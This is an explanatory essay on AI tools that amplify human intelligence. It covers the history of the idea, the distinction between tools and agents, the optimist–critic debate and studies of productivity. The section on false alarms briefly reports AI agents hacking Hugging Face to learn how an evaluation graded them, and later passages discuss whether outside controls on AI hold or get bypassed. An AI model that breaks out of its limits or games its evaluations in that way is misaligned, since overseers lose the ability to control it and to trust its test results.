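# AI tools that amplify human intelligence: catastrophe or benefit?

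## What does it mean for an AI tool to amplify human intelligence?

Intelligence amplification, also called augmentation, is the use of machines to help a person think while that person stays in charge of the work. The machine might help them find things out, work through a problem, write, forecast or design something. For much of the idea's history, its supporters were friendly rivals of people working on artificial intelligence, who wanted to build machines that do the thinking alone. Large language models, the text-writing programs behind today's chatbots, have blurred that distinction because the same program can advise a person or do the job without them.

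Optimists see these tools as the latest in a long line of inventions, going back to writing, that left people better off. Critics answer that such tools make malicious people more capable too. They add that the tools may concentrate power, weaken the abilities of people who rely on them, and speed up the development of machines that don't need a human user.

### Where the idea came from

The term comes from *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. He complained that people had built a civilisation they no longer understood, and that no genius was coming to sort it out, since intelligence tests found very few people with an IQ above 150 and none above 200. He compared this to the Romans' engineering problems, which breeding stronger slaves could not have solved but the steam engine, much later, did. A modern workman had a thousand horsepower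 at his disposal, though his own muscles supplied about a tenth of one, and Ashby calculated that an amplifier with the same ratio would give a brain-worker an IQ of a million.

The mechanism depends on treating intelligence as selection. A random source will eventually produce every possible answer, so the hard part is picking the right one. Picking one of N equally likely items is a selection of log₂ N bits. Suppose a man needs a plumber, knows only Brown and Green, and chooses Green, which is a selection of 1 bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits. The man's small choice has led to a much larger selection, and a machine could do the secretary's part.

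The original intelligence amplifier, proposed by Ashby, was closer to what we now call an agent than to a tool. A person would name some conditions for an economy, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and no family on less than £500 a year, and engineers would couple a machine to that economy. The machine would keep trying changes until the conditions held and then stop, all "without further reference to the designer". This makes it unlike the bulldozer engine to which TIME's *Science* column compared it, because a driver controls a bulldozer the whole time. The person using Ashby's machine would only choose the conditions, and nothing in the design protected whatever they left out.

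In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), J. C. R. Licklider proposed a division of labour that kept people involved throughout. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. The proposal followed from a log he kept of his own working hours in 1957, which showed that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours, for example, plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious as soon as he finished them. He distinguished his proposal from automation and from the large control systems of the day, in which human operators mostly did the tasks that engineers had been unable to automate.

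Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He called it "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and thought machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of the tasks people then considered their own. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. That left about five years to build the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he said the fifteen might be 10 or 500. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years".

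Two years later, Douglas Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) turned the idea into a research programme at the Stanford Research Institute. Engelbart defined augmentation as raising a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their needs, and solve it. This included finding quicker and better solutions, and solving problems that had looked hopeless. He illustrated this with an architect working at a screen with a computer "clerk". The architect sketches the building and tries out walls and windows. The clerk redraws the view and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

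Engelbart's team at first rejected the phrase "intelligence amplifier" because they did not plan to make anyone cleverer. They accepted it after deciding that the added intelligence would belong to the whole system of a trained person and their language, methods and equipment, while the person's native intelligence stayed the same. To show how much the equipment matters, the team tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. The writing was slower, larger and less precise, and Engelbart wondered what kind of government or science people could have developed with no better pen.

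### Tools, agents, augmentation and automation

All three proposals divide work between a person and a machine. We can describe any such division by asking who sets the goal, who chooses each action, and who checks the result before it takes effect.

In augmentation, a person sets the goal, makes the decisions and acts on the result, while the AI supplies material. In automation, the AI carries out a task that a person would otherwise do. A person set the goal at some point, but the AI decides how to reach it, and its work may get little or no checking. An AI tool returns information or drafts and leaves action to a person, while an AI agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction.

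Augmentation and automation overlap, mainly because small tasks are part of larger ones. Engelbart's clerk augmented the architect by automating the glare calculation. Much of the argument over whether a product "augments" or "automates" comes from people looking at tasks of different sizes.

The tool half of the vocabulary owes most to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised a non-profit that was working on the dangers of advanced AI for overlooking the distinction. His example, in the passage that a forum user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores several routes, displays the best one, and leaves the driver free to ignore it. He wrote the difference as two short programs:

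- A tool (1) calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the data it already has, and (2) shows the user that calculation, with A's likely effects and the alternatives.
- An agent (1) makes the same calculation and (2) carries out A.

Only the last line differs. Karnofsky found this reassuring, since programmers could run almost any software in tool mode. Several commenters on the repost drew the opposite lesson, that anyone with a powerful tool is a short step from having a powerful agent. The essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that economic pressure favours taking that step.

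The definition fits language models imperfectly, because they write text and do not obviously contain a separate stage that ranks actions against a parameter. The second line of the program still applies reasonably well, since one can ask whether the output goes through a person before it affects the world. Karnofsky's further claim, that a tool gives no reason to expect deception, applies less well because it relied on a clean split between calculating and displaying.

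The AI researcher François Chollet distinguished three kinds of AI in *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*. Cognitive assistance helps people understand the world and make better decisions. Cognitive automation performs tasks that humans normally perform. Cognitive autonomy would mean artificial minds that set their own goals and exist for their own sake. Agents don't fit neatly into one category. They usually get their goal from a person, which makes them automation, but they choose how to reach it, which is some of what people fear about autonomy. Chollet called autonomy science fiction for the foreseeable future and held that AI could not adapt to situations its makers had not planned for. He was writing when driverless taxis had only just begun to carry passengers, and the second claim has held up poorly because agents now work through long tasks that nobody scripted.

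His point that assistance and automation use the same technology holds up better. An image generator, for example, changes from automation to assistance when it is built into a design program, where it extends what a designer can do.

For example, a hospital could use the same language model in three ways. A doctor could describe a patient's chest pain, ask the model what she may have missed, and order a test after reading the possibilities it lists. She could also have the model draft a discharge letter and a prescription, which she would correct and sign. Or the hospital could connect the model to its records and ordering software, so that the system reads incoming results, picks treatments and sends prescriptions to the pharmacy without a doctor overseeing it.

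| Use of the model | Who sets the goal | Who chooses each action | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The doctor | The doctor | The doctor, before acting |
| Drafter | The doctor | The system proposes, the doctor accepts or changes | The doctor, before signing |
| Unattended decision-maker | The hospital, once, in advance | The system | Nobody, before the patient gets the drug |

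The model itself is the same in the morning and at night, so "tool" and "agent" describe a model together with the software and permissions around it, rather than the model alone. Drafting is harder to classify. If the doctor has forty letters to sign and stops reading them, the work has become automation, even though the hospital's paperwork still describes it as augmentation. Researchers call this overreliance, which means accepting output that the user should have questioned or rejected.

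### More able with the tool, or without it?

A person can stay in charge of a tool and still become less capable by using it. The complexity scientist David Krakauer divides cognitive artefacts, meaning objects that hold or process information for us, into complementary and competitive ones. The philosopher John Danaher examined this distinction in a 2016 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The abacus is complementary because practised users can picture the beads and calculate quickly without one. The pocket calculator is competitive because it multiplies 1,237 by 456 at once without showing the method, so a user who loses it is no better at arithmetic than before and possibly worse.

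Krakauer counts AI among the competitive kind and worries less about a rebellious machine than about apps that navigate or choose for people until they lose the habit of judgement. Danaher found the distinction useful but too tidy. He suspected a spectrum, and pointed out that a notepad and pen fit neither category, since he thinks far better with them than without but they do not think for him. He also drew on the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, who had observed that artefacts change the task. Remembering with a to-do list, for example, means writing, keeping and checking the list rather than searching one's memory. The benefits may then justify losing the old skill, as they did with writing, which Plato's Socrates expected to ruin people's memories.

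Danaher would not accept this precedent as decisive, though. Writing left people plenty of other mental work to move into, but a technology that outperformed them at every kind of mental work might not.

Engelbart and Krakauer imply different tests. If intelligence belongs to the person and their equipment together, Engelbart's test is the augmentation gain, or how much better a person performs with AI than without it. Krakauer's test is whether the person, once the AI is taken away, can do more or less than before they ever used it. Someone can pass the first test and fail the second, and later sections examine how often that happens. The result presumably depends here too on how the person uses the AI. For example, a pupil can ask a chatbot to explain long multiplication or just to do the homework.

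### What would count as catastrophe or benefit

Catastrophe means harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over society, or human extinction. Lost jobs, botched diagnoses and widespread fraud fall short of that, so they are ordinary harms to weigh against the benefits.

"Net catastrophe" can mean either that a disaster happens and dwarfs whatever good the tools did, or that the tools raise the odds of disaster by more than their benefits justify. People who have to decide about AI today can only assess the second kind. In that sense, the tools are a net benefit if the good they do, including any risk they remove (for instance, by helping researchers develop a vaccine sooner), outweighs the risk they add.

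A tool's benefits and harms depend on the alternative it is compared with, and people who disagree about a tool often have different alternatives in mind. Suppose a chatbot helps nurses but would also help a poisoner. If the alternative is a world with no such tools, every benefit and every harm counts. If the alternative is releasing the chatbot a year later, after more testing, the only benefit that counts is the extra year of help to nurses, and the only harm that counts is what waiting would have prevented. If the alternative is a chatbot that refuses questions about poisons, nearly all the benefit to nurses drops out of the comparison because both chatbots provide it. An optimist who compares the chatbot with nothing and a critic who compares it with a slower or safer version can both be right.

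Augmentation could end in catastrophe by five main routes:

1. Misuse: a tool that helps a biologist or a programmer can also help someone who wants to kill a great many people.
2. Concentrated power: a small group whose tools amplify it far more than everyone else could take lasting control.
3. Weakened human judgement: people who stop practising and stop checking may fail to notice a disastrous error, or be unable to correct it.
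4. A slide into autonomous agents: users and firms may give up one approval after another until nobody is directing systems that run important things.
5. Faster development of dangerous AI: tools that speed up AI researchers may bring hazardous systems into being before anyone knows how to control them.

Misuse, concentrated power and weakened judgement can all occur while an AI remains only a tool. Gwern points out that people can use even a safe tool for bad ends, and a tool that only displays answers could also entrench a government or dull its users' judgement. When tools gradually become agents or speed up research, the danger comes from the systems that follow, so a tool that has done no harm itself could still have contributed to either risk.

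## Why do optimists say the fears are overstated?

Most optimists accept that people will do some harm with AI tools, but doubt that the harm will be catastrophic or outweigh the good. Some of their reasons are much stronger than others, and the most famous one is not the strongest.

### Smarter people, better lives

The most famous case comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in a 2023 essay for a16z, the firm he co-founded. The firm invests in AI companies, so he stands to gain if readers believe him. His main argument is short:

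1. Intelligence improves nearly every outcome in human life.
2. AI augments human intelligence.
3. So AI can improve nearly everything people care about.

Andreessen bases the first premise on research about individuals. Smarter people tend to do better at school and at work, earn more, stay healthier, live longer and report more satisfaction with their lives. He also credits intelligence with the progress from mud huts to modern medicine. He estimates that living standards have risen about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years, but doesn't show how he got that figure.

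The argument becomes doubtful when it infers a better society from smarter individuals. This research compares people with one another, and some of what the smarter ones gain is relative. If twenty people apply for one job and a chatbot improves all twenty applications, still only one of them gets the job. Occupational status, which is on Andreessen's list, is entirely relative, and income and leadership partly are. Health is different, because one person's recovery doesn't make anyone else less healthy.

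The effects of greater ability also depend on people's goals. It can make a fraudster better at fraud, and nothing on the list measures whether people want good things. The research concerns a lifelong trait, so only experiments with chatbots can show whether subscribing to one has similar effects.

Andreessen has a partial reply in his discussion of jobs. He argues that when a tool makes workers more productive, prices fall and customers spend what they save on new things, which creates work for other people. Everyone can enjoy cheaper goods at once, so they are not a relative advantage. This is a good reason to expect the average person to gain. But he goes much further and concludes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". He says the cycle would repeat even if AI did the new jobs as well, which assumes that employers would keep finding work they would rather pay a person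 to do.

None of this bears much on the risk of catastrophe, because a technology can improve the average outcome and also make the worst one more likely. Andreessen addresses the worst case separately. He calls the idea of AI killing everyone a category error, arguing that AI is code that people own and control, that it doesn't want anything, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. But a terrorist or dictator could use a chatbot to do harm even if the chatbot wants nothing, and a program can pursue a goal without being alive, as a chess engine does. Andreessen himself expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", which makes a toaster a poor comparison.

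### A long record of false alarms

Andreessen's other argument is about the critics. He writes that every technology that mattered set off a moral panic, a contagious belief that it would destroy society or the world. People panicked about electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet, and the world survived them all. By this reasoning, the people panicking about AI are probably wrong too.

Andreessen admits that many technologies have led to bad outcomes and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about, but he complains that hysteria makes the real problems harder to deal with. He also suspects the critics' motives. Borrowing terms from American Prohibition, he divides them into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who profit from restrictions. He counts people who are paid to warn about AI as bootleggers. By that standard, an investor who praises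 AI is a bootlegger too. Andreessen accepts that readers should judge the arguments on their merits.

If people panic about nearly every new technology, their panic about AI is hardly evidence that AI is dangerous, but a record of false alarms isn't evidence of safety either. Suppose a historian finds 100 technologies that people feared would end civilisation, and none of them did. Even if each had carried a 3 per cent chance of doing so, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none did (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 100 false alarms cannot rule out a risk of 2 or 3 per cent from the next technology, which would be an enormous risk to take with everyone's lives. This calculation also assumes that AI resembles the other hundred technologies, which critics deny.

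The historical record is even weaker evidence about human extinction, because any historian who exists will find that humanity survived, whether the risk from each past technology was one in a million or one in three. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence, since survival is still more likely if the risks were small. The problem mostly disappears for disasters that leave many survivors. Historians can count wars, famines and poisonings, so the past is a better guide to catastrophes that kill millions than to those that would kill everyone.

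Some warnings also look false only because people acted on them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who are optimists themselves, give examples in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. American steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all competed by skimping on safety until regulators made them bear the cost. The worries about steamboats were justified, and the boats became safer because regulators acted.

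The early weeks of COVID-19 show the danger of relying too heavily on how things usually go. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers" extrapolated the rise in infections and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" noted that most of the world changes slowly most of the time, and they doubted the worst forecasts even if they couldn't say why. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* uses this episode to argue against dismissing AI catastrophe as too speculative. The project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress in AI, admits that it could have picked a scare that came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. It argues that uncertainty about a danger doesn't justify acting as if the danger had been ruled out.

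Reassuring forecasts have a poor record as well. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, relays law professor Matthew Tokson's warning that people are very bad at predicting what will become of a technology. This should worry anyone who writes that something "never will" happen.

Optimists can fairly say that nobody can act on every alarm. If governments had banned whatever frightened people, they would have banned electric light, so it makes sense to require more than fear before restricting something. Andreessen asks critics for a testable hypothesis and a way to tell when the danger is getting close. His request is reasonable, and by 2026 the critics had something to offer in response.

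Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, counts at least one wave of alarm about AI every year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Sinha is about equally tired of the utopian hype. A researcher's public resignation from Anthropic helped trigger the September 2026 wave, but so did a break-in, which Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) recount in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. This was far from a catastrophe, but it did happen, and a long list of imagined dangers is a poor reason to ignore it.

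### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument than Andreessen's, because it doesn't depend on AI staying weak. They compare AI to electricity and accept that its capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The danger in advanced AI would come from its power, meaning its ability to change the world, rather than from its intelligence.
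2. People have always gained power from tools, and AI is another tool, so the fair comparison is between AI and people using AI.
3. AI will take decades to transform important work, which gives people time to adapt.
4. People have many ways to limit what an AI system can do, short of approving its every action.
5. So people can probably keep control of advanced AI without drastic measures.

Comparing AI with people who use AI is similar to Engelbart's view that intelligence belongs to the trained person and the equipment together. Narayanan and Kapoor credit knowledge and tools for modern humans' ability to alter the planet's climate, which their distant ancestors lacked despite having much the same bodies and brains. On this view, better AI would make both AI and the people using it more capable.

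Optimists concede that chess is an exception, since a person paired with a chess engine can hardly do better than follow its moves. But they think few real tasks reward fast calculation as chess does. When a task does, such as running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole. Optimists have tied this view to two predictions, which later sections test: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

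Optimists who expect slow change distinguish between the invention of an AI method, the development of products that use it, and the years that people and organisations spend adjusting. Factory owners who installed electric motors saw little benefit for decades, until they rearranged their factories around production lines. Caution slows adoption further in high-stakes work. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

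Hospitals had good reason to be wary of newer tools. The software company Epic built one to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which was no help to a doctor who had not yet spotted the infection.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that engineers have many ways to control an AI between trusting it completely and having a person approve everything it does, since the approver tends to stop checking. Engineers can audit a system before release and monitor it afterwards, add circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a threshold, make its actions reversible, and give it access only to what its job requires. They expect firms to want such measures, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be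 good business. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and headed for closure.

The AI Futures Project disputes nearly all of this. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, while the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. Good AI sepsis predictors still don't exist, but 76 per cent of doctors in one study used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The project also doubts that firms are so careful. In 2025, after an untested update, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Its developer briefly took it down, and millions of people went on asking it for facts after it returned.

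The two sides are partly measuring different things. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. A doctor who asks ChatGPT whether she has missed anything still makes the decision herself. The use of AI for advice can spread quickly because people need nobody's permission to ask for it, but handing decisions over to machines may still be slow.

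This only partly saves the argument, because a little advice can matter a great deal. The AI Futures Project cites the American tariffs of 2025, whose odd arithmetic matched what four popular AI models recommended when people asked them for a tariff policy. The government denies that AI was the source, but if an official did use it, one short conversation was enough to shape the policy.

A deeper disagreement is whether people using AI will keep up with AI working alone. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for machine ability to stop at the human level. It argues that assuming today's best forecasters have reached the limit is like seeing that the fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour and taking that for the speed of light. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that this misreads them, because they never tied human ability to biology and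 they expect better tools, including AI, to keep raising it.

That is a fair correction, but it doesn't address the hard case, in which a person adds nothing to what the AI can do alone. Chess is such a case. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as an exception, while their opponents expect the same to happen in other fields.

There is a similar dispute over control. The AI Futures Project thinks that audits and access limits suit an AI about as capable as people are, and could give people valuable time. It compares using them against a far more capable AI to relying on a secure web connection when Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, is after you. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide argues that many of the limits on an AI's power come from what people let it access, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. This holds as long as people maintain the limits, and the Hugging Face break-in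 suggests they sometimes fail to.

In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor changed their position somewhat, or at least stated their conditions more clearly, in response to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepted their slow timetable for jobs but not their confidence about safety. A post on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, similarly argues that their essay is probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but questions whether the labour market is the issue that matters.

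Kapoor and Narayanan replied to Thompson in May, in *AI as Normal Technology*, that their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on whether society invests in defences that work even when dangerous tools are widely available. They concede that governments have been reluctant to invest in such defences. Their case does not depend on slow adoption, because an attacker needn't wait for any organisation to change its habits. So the 2025 essay's most comforting claim, that society has decades to adapt, offers little comfort about biological or computer attacks.

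A bigger change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. The 2025 guide said the thesis would hold even then, because obstacles in the outside world would still slow things down. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (July 2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He still did not expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

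Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that by November they were starting a research organisation, partly to measure AI's progress towards self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. By contrast, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, although the amount of code is only a rough guide to research progress.

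No one knows how soon the exception might apply, but informed estimates of the chance that it will be soon are not low. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the more sceptical Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, one that leaves AI more competent than any human expert, at above 50 per cent. Erdil puts it at around 20 per cent, which is still high enough to make "unless and until" a large qualification.

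### Would a less intelligent humanity be safer?

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the "reversal test" in 2006 as a check on people's habit of preferring things as they are. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to make humans more intelligent. Under the test, if they don't think it would be good to make humans less intelligent either, they should explain why the present level happens to be the best one.

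Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways to raise human intelligence, blogs as tsvibt, in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he applied the test to the danger of human extinction from AI:

1. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk.
2. The present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one.
3. So making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

He calls this a three-line proof but then admits that it isn't one. A critic can reject the first line by arguing that people too dull to enrich uranium would never have built a nuclear bomb, and people too dull to program would never build a dangerous AI. The obvious reply about the bomb is that the weapons already exist, and making everyone duller now would leave them with worse custodians. But ignorance might still offer some protection against a danger that nobody has yet created.

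A critic can also argue that the present level of intelligence is special because laws, locks and exams all assume roughly the abilities people now have. A sudden change in either direction would disrupt them. That is a good argument for raising intelligence slowly, but hardly for never raising it.

The test is much less convincing when applied to AI tools than to brains. Cleverer people would still be human, and a generation of cleverer children would take decades to grow up. AI tools improve every few months while their users stay the same, and the changes that make a tool a better adviser often also make it better at working alone. As the tool improves, the person contributes a smaller share of their combined ability.

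Tools also arrive unevenly, and Benson-Tilsen himself makes wide access a condition. If nearly everyone becomes more capable, he argues, the majority can keep dangerous people in check, but a small group with sole access could escape that check. He grants that some people would use extra ability to do more harm, and mentions those who sold cigarettes and leaded petrol. (His other arguments, about what cleverer AI researchers would do, come up later.)

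Critics of AI can answer the test differently when it is applied to tools. Many thoughtful people think less capable AI would be safer, at least for now, though hardly anyone thinks the same of a less intelligent humanity. These critics can't easily be accused of just preferring the status quo, because AI is improving so fast that holding it at today's level would be a drastic change. The test works better for familiar tools. Few people would try to make the world safer by taking away search engines and spreadsheets, so anyone who objects to modestly improving them should explain why.

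### What each argument predicts

Andreessen's request for a testable hypothesis applies to optimists too. Their arguments lead to different predictions, some much easier to check than others.

| Argument | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence improves nearly everything (Andreessen) | People do better work with AI, and the gains show up in prices, wages and health across society | Individuals gain, but mostly at one another's expense |
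| Past alarms were false (Andreessen) | Dated warnings expire, and the harms that do occur stay small enough to repair | The events that critics described in advance begin to happen, and get worse |
| AI is a normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | People using AI match or beat AI alone at most real tasks, high-stakes work changes slowly, and outside controls hold | People make strong AI systems worse by intervening, or agents keep getting round their controls |
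| The reversal test (Benson-Tilsen) | As access widens, people catch more errors and defenders gain at least as much as attackers | Attackers gain more than defenders, or users' own judgement gets worse |

Experiments and economic statistics can settle many questions about work, decisions and skills. They are much less useful for judging the risk of catastrophe, because a period without a rare disaster is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, there would still be about a 90 per cent chance of ten years without a disaster. Smaller events, such as an attack that would have failed without AI or an agent that gets past its controls, are more informative. Narayanan and Kapoor want to turn their public leaderboard of AI agents into an early warning system that would show when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field.

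## How much more do people produce with AI tools?

The productivity gain from AI tools is easy to measure in customer support, because you can count how many problems a worker resolves in an hour. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 support workers who got an AI assistant at different times, so those still waiting could serve as a comparison. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour.

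In the first version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the productivity gain at 34 per cent for new and low-skilled workers, against 14 per cent on average. The most skilled workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. A likely reason is that the assistant passed on the habits of good workers, which beginners lacked and the best workers already had.

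A later experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, found much the same pattern, but the gains depended on what was measured. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how the company randomly chose which of its chat workers got an AI assistant. It diagnosed the customer's problem and suggested a reply, which the worker could edit or ignore. Workers with the assistant finished chats sooner and got better ratings. But their customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as other workers' customers did, so there is no sign that the assistant helped solve more problems.

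The weaker workers again gained most. The top fifth got worse, with lower ratings and more customers getting in touch again. These workers handle several chats at once, and the best ones spent longer away from each chat and took longer to reply when they used the assistant. Ni and colleagues suspect the assistant disrupted a routine that had been working well.

### METR's two software trials

Early trials in software also found gains. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI cut the time they spent on it by about 21 per cent, with a wide margin of error. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, later found the opposite, that AI increased the time people spent on tasks.

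For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers brought 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to be done with or without access to AI. Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. They took 19 per cent longer with it, but afterwards still believed that it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

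The slowdown makes some sense, because an expert who knows a large old program thoroughly has less to learn from an assistant and may lose time correcting it. Sixteen people are a small sample, though, and the AI models they used are long out of date. The gap of almost 40 percentage points between the developers' estimates and the measured results is more relevant today, because it is a reason to distrust anyone's impression of how much AI helps them, including one's own.

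METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Between them they worked on more than 800 tasks. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, were:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
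| New developers, late 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR reports the later results as a "speedup" of -18% and -4%, where the minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI. Both ranges include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR considers its second trial unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

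For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her ten hours by hand. AI would cut four of them to two hours each and save no time on the other six, so her total would fall from 100 hours to 68. If she leaves those four out of the trial because she doesn't want to do them by hand, METR would measure only the other six and conclude that AI had saved her no time.

The true gain was therefore probably larger than METR measured, though nobody knows by how much. Working time was also hard to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran and weren't sure how many hours to report. The developers' refusal to give up AI suggests that they found it valuable, but developers in the first trial had also believed, wrongly, that it was helping them.

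METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers that spring, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more value they produced were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR asked the question. This difference is plausible. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but she would never have spent a week on it without AI.

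Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people gave answers of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR found public work by two of them and judged that both had exaggerated.

People also use AI for only part of their work. METR (2026) starts from an estimate that AI cuts the time a task takes by 80 per cent when people use it. If those tasks make up 11 per cent of all work, a standard economic formula gives only about 17 per cent more output. METR thinks even that is probably too high, because the tasks people give to a chatbot are not typical of their work. Workers report even smaller savings across whole occupations. *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, a 2025 paper on AI in organisations, cites a study of eleven occupations in Denmark in which chatbot users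 reported saving about 2.8 per cent of their working hours.

### From code to software that people use

A programmer's work passes through several stages before anyone else benefits from it. She saves a set of changes to the code, called a commit. She then bundles her commits into a "pull request" for colleagues to review and add to the project. Eventually someone publishes a new version, called a release.

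*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured AI's effect at each stage of software development, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. With all the tools combined, commits (saved changes to code) rose by 180 per cent, the number of projects people worked on by 50 per cent, and releases by only 30 per cent.

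The 180 per cent figure needs some care. Demirer and colleagues reached it by adding together the effects of three kinds of tool, which they measured on different groups of developers:

- Autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, raised commits by 36 per cent and releases by 10 per cent.
- Agents that write code while the developer supervises raised commits by 109 per cent and releases by 20 per cent.
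- Agents that work unattended added another 34 per cent to commits. They couldn't publish releases themselves, so the 30 per cent figure leaves them out.

Only autocomplete is clearly augmentation in the strict sense, and it raised commits about a third as much as supervised agents did. The largest gains came from software that does more of the work itself.

This was not a randomised trial, and people may adopt a tool just when they are about to get busy. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by looking at Docker, a popular programming tool that doesn't use AI. Developers who adopted it made 23 per cent more commits in the long run, so the timing of adoption might explain some of AI's apparent effect, but probably not most of it.

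The gains had shrunk further by the time software reached the public. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the app stores studied. The share of new iPhone apps that got fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 per cent. Many of the extra apps may have been poor, or people may have limited time to try new ones. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI might be doing more good.

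### Inside one company

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by completed pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company bought its staff as much AI as they wanted, so most firms should probably expect smaller gains.

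Output doubled in ten months, from 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer to 44.3. Some of that rise might have happened without AI. He et al. compared each developer's change with that of coworkers in the same months and attributed a 46 per cent increase to AI. This figure is uncertain because developers chose how much to use the tools. The heaviest users produced about three times as much as before and light users gained nothing, but productive people may have had more use for AI.

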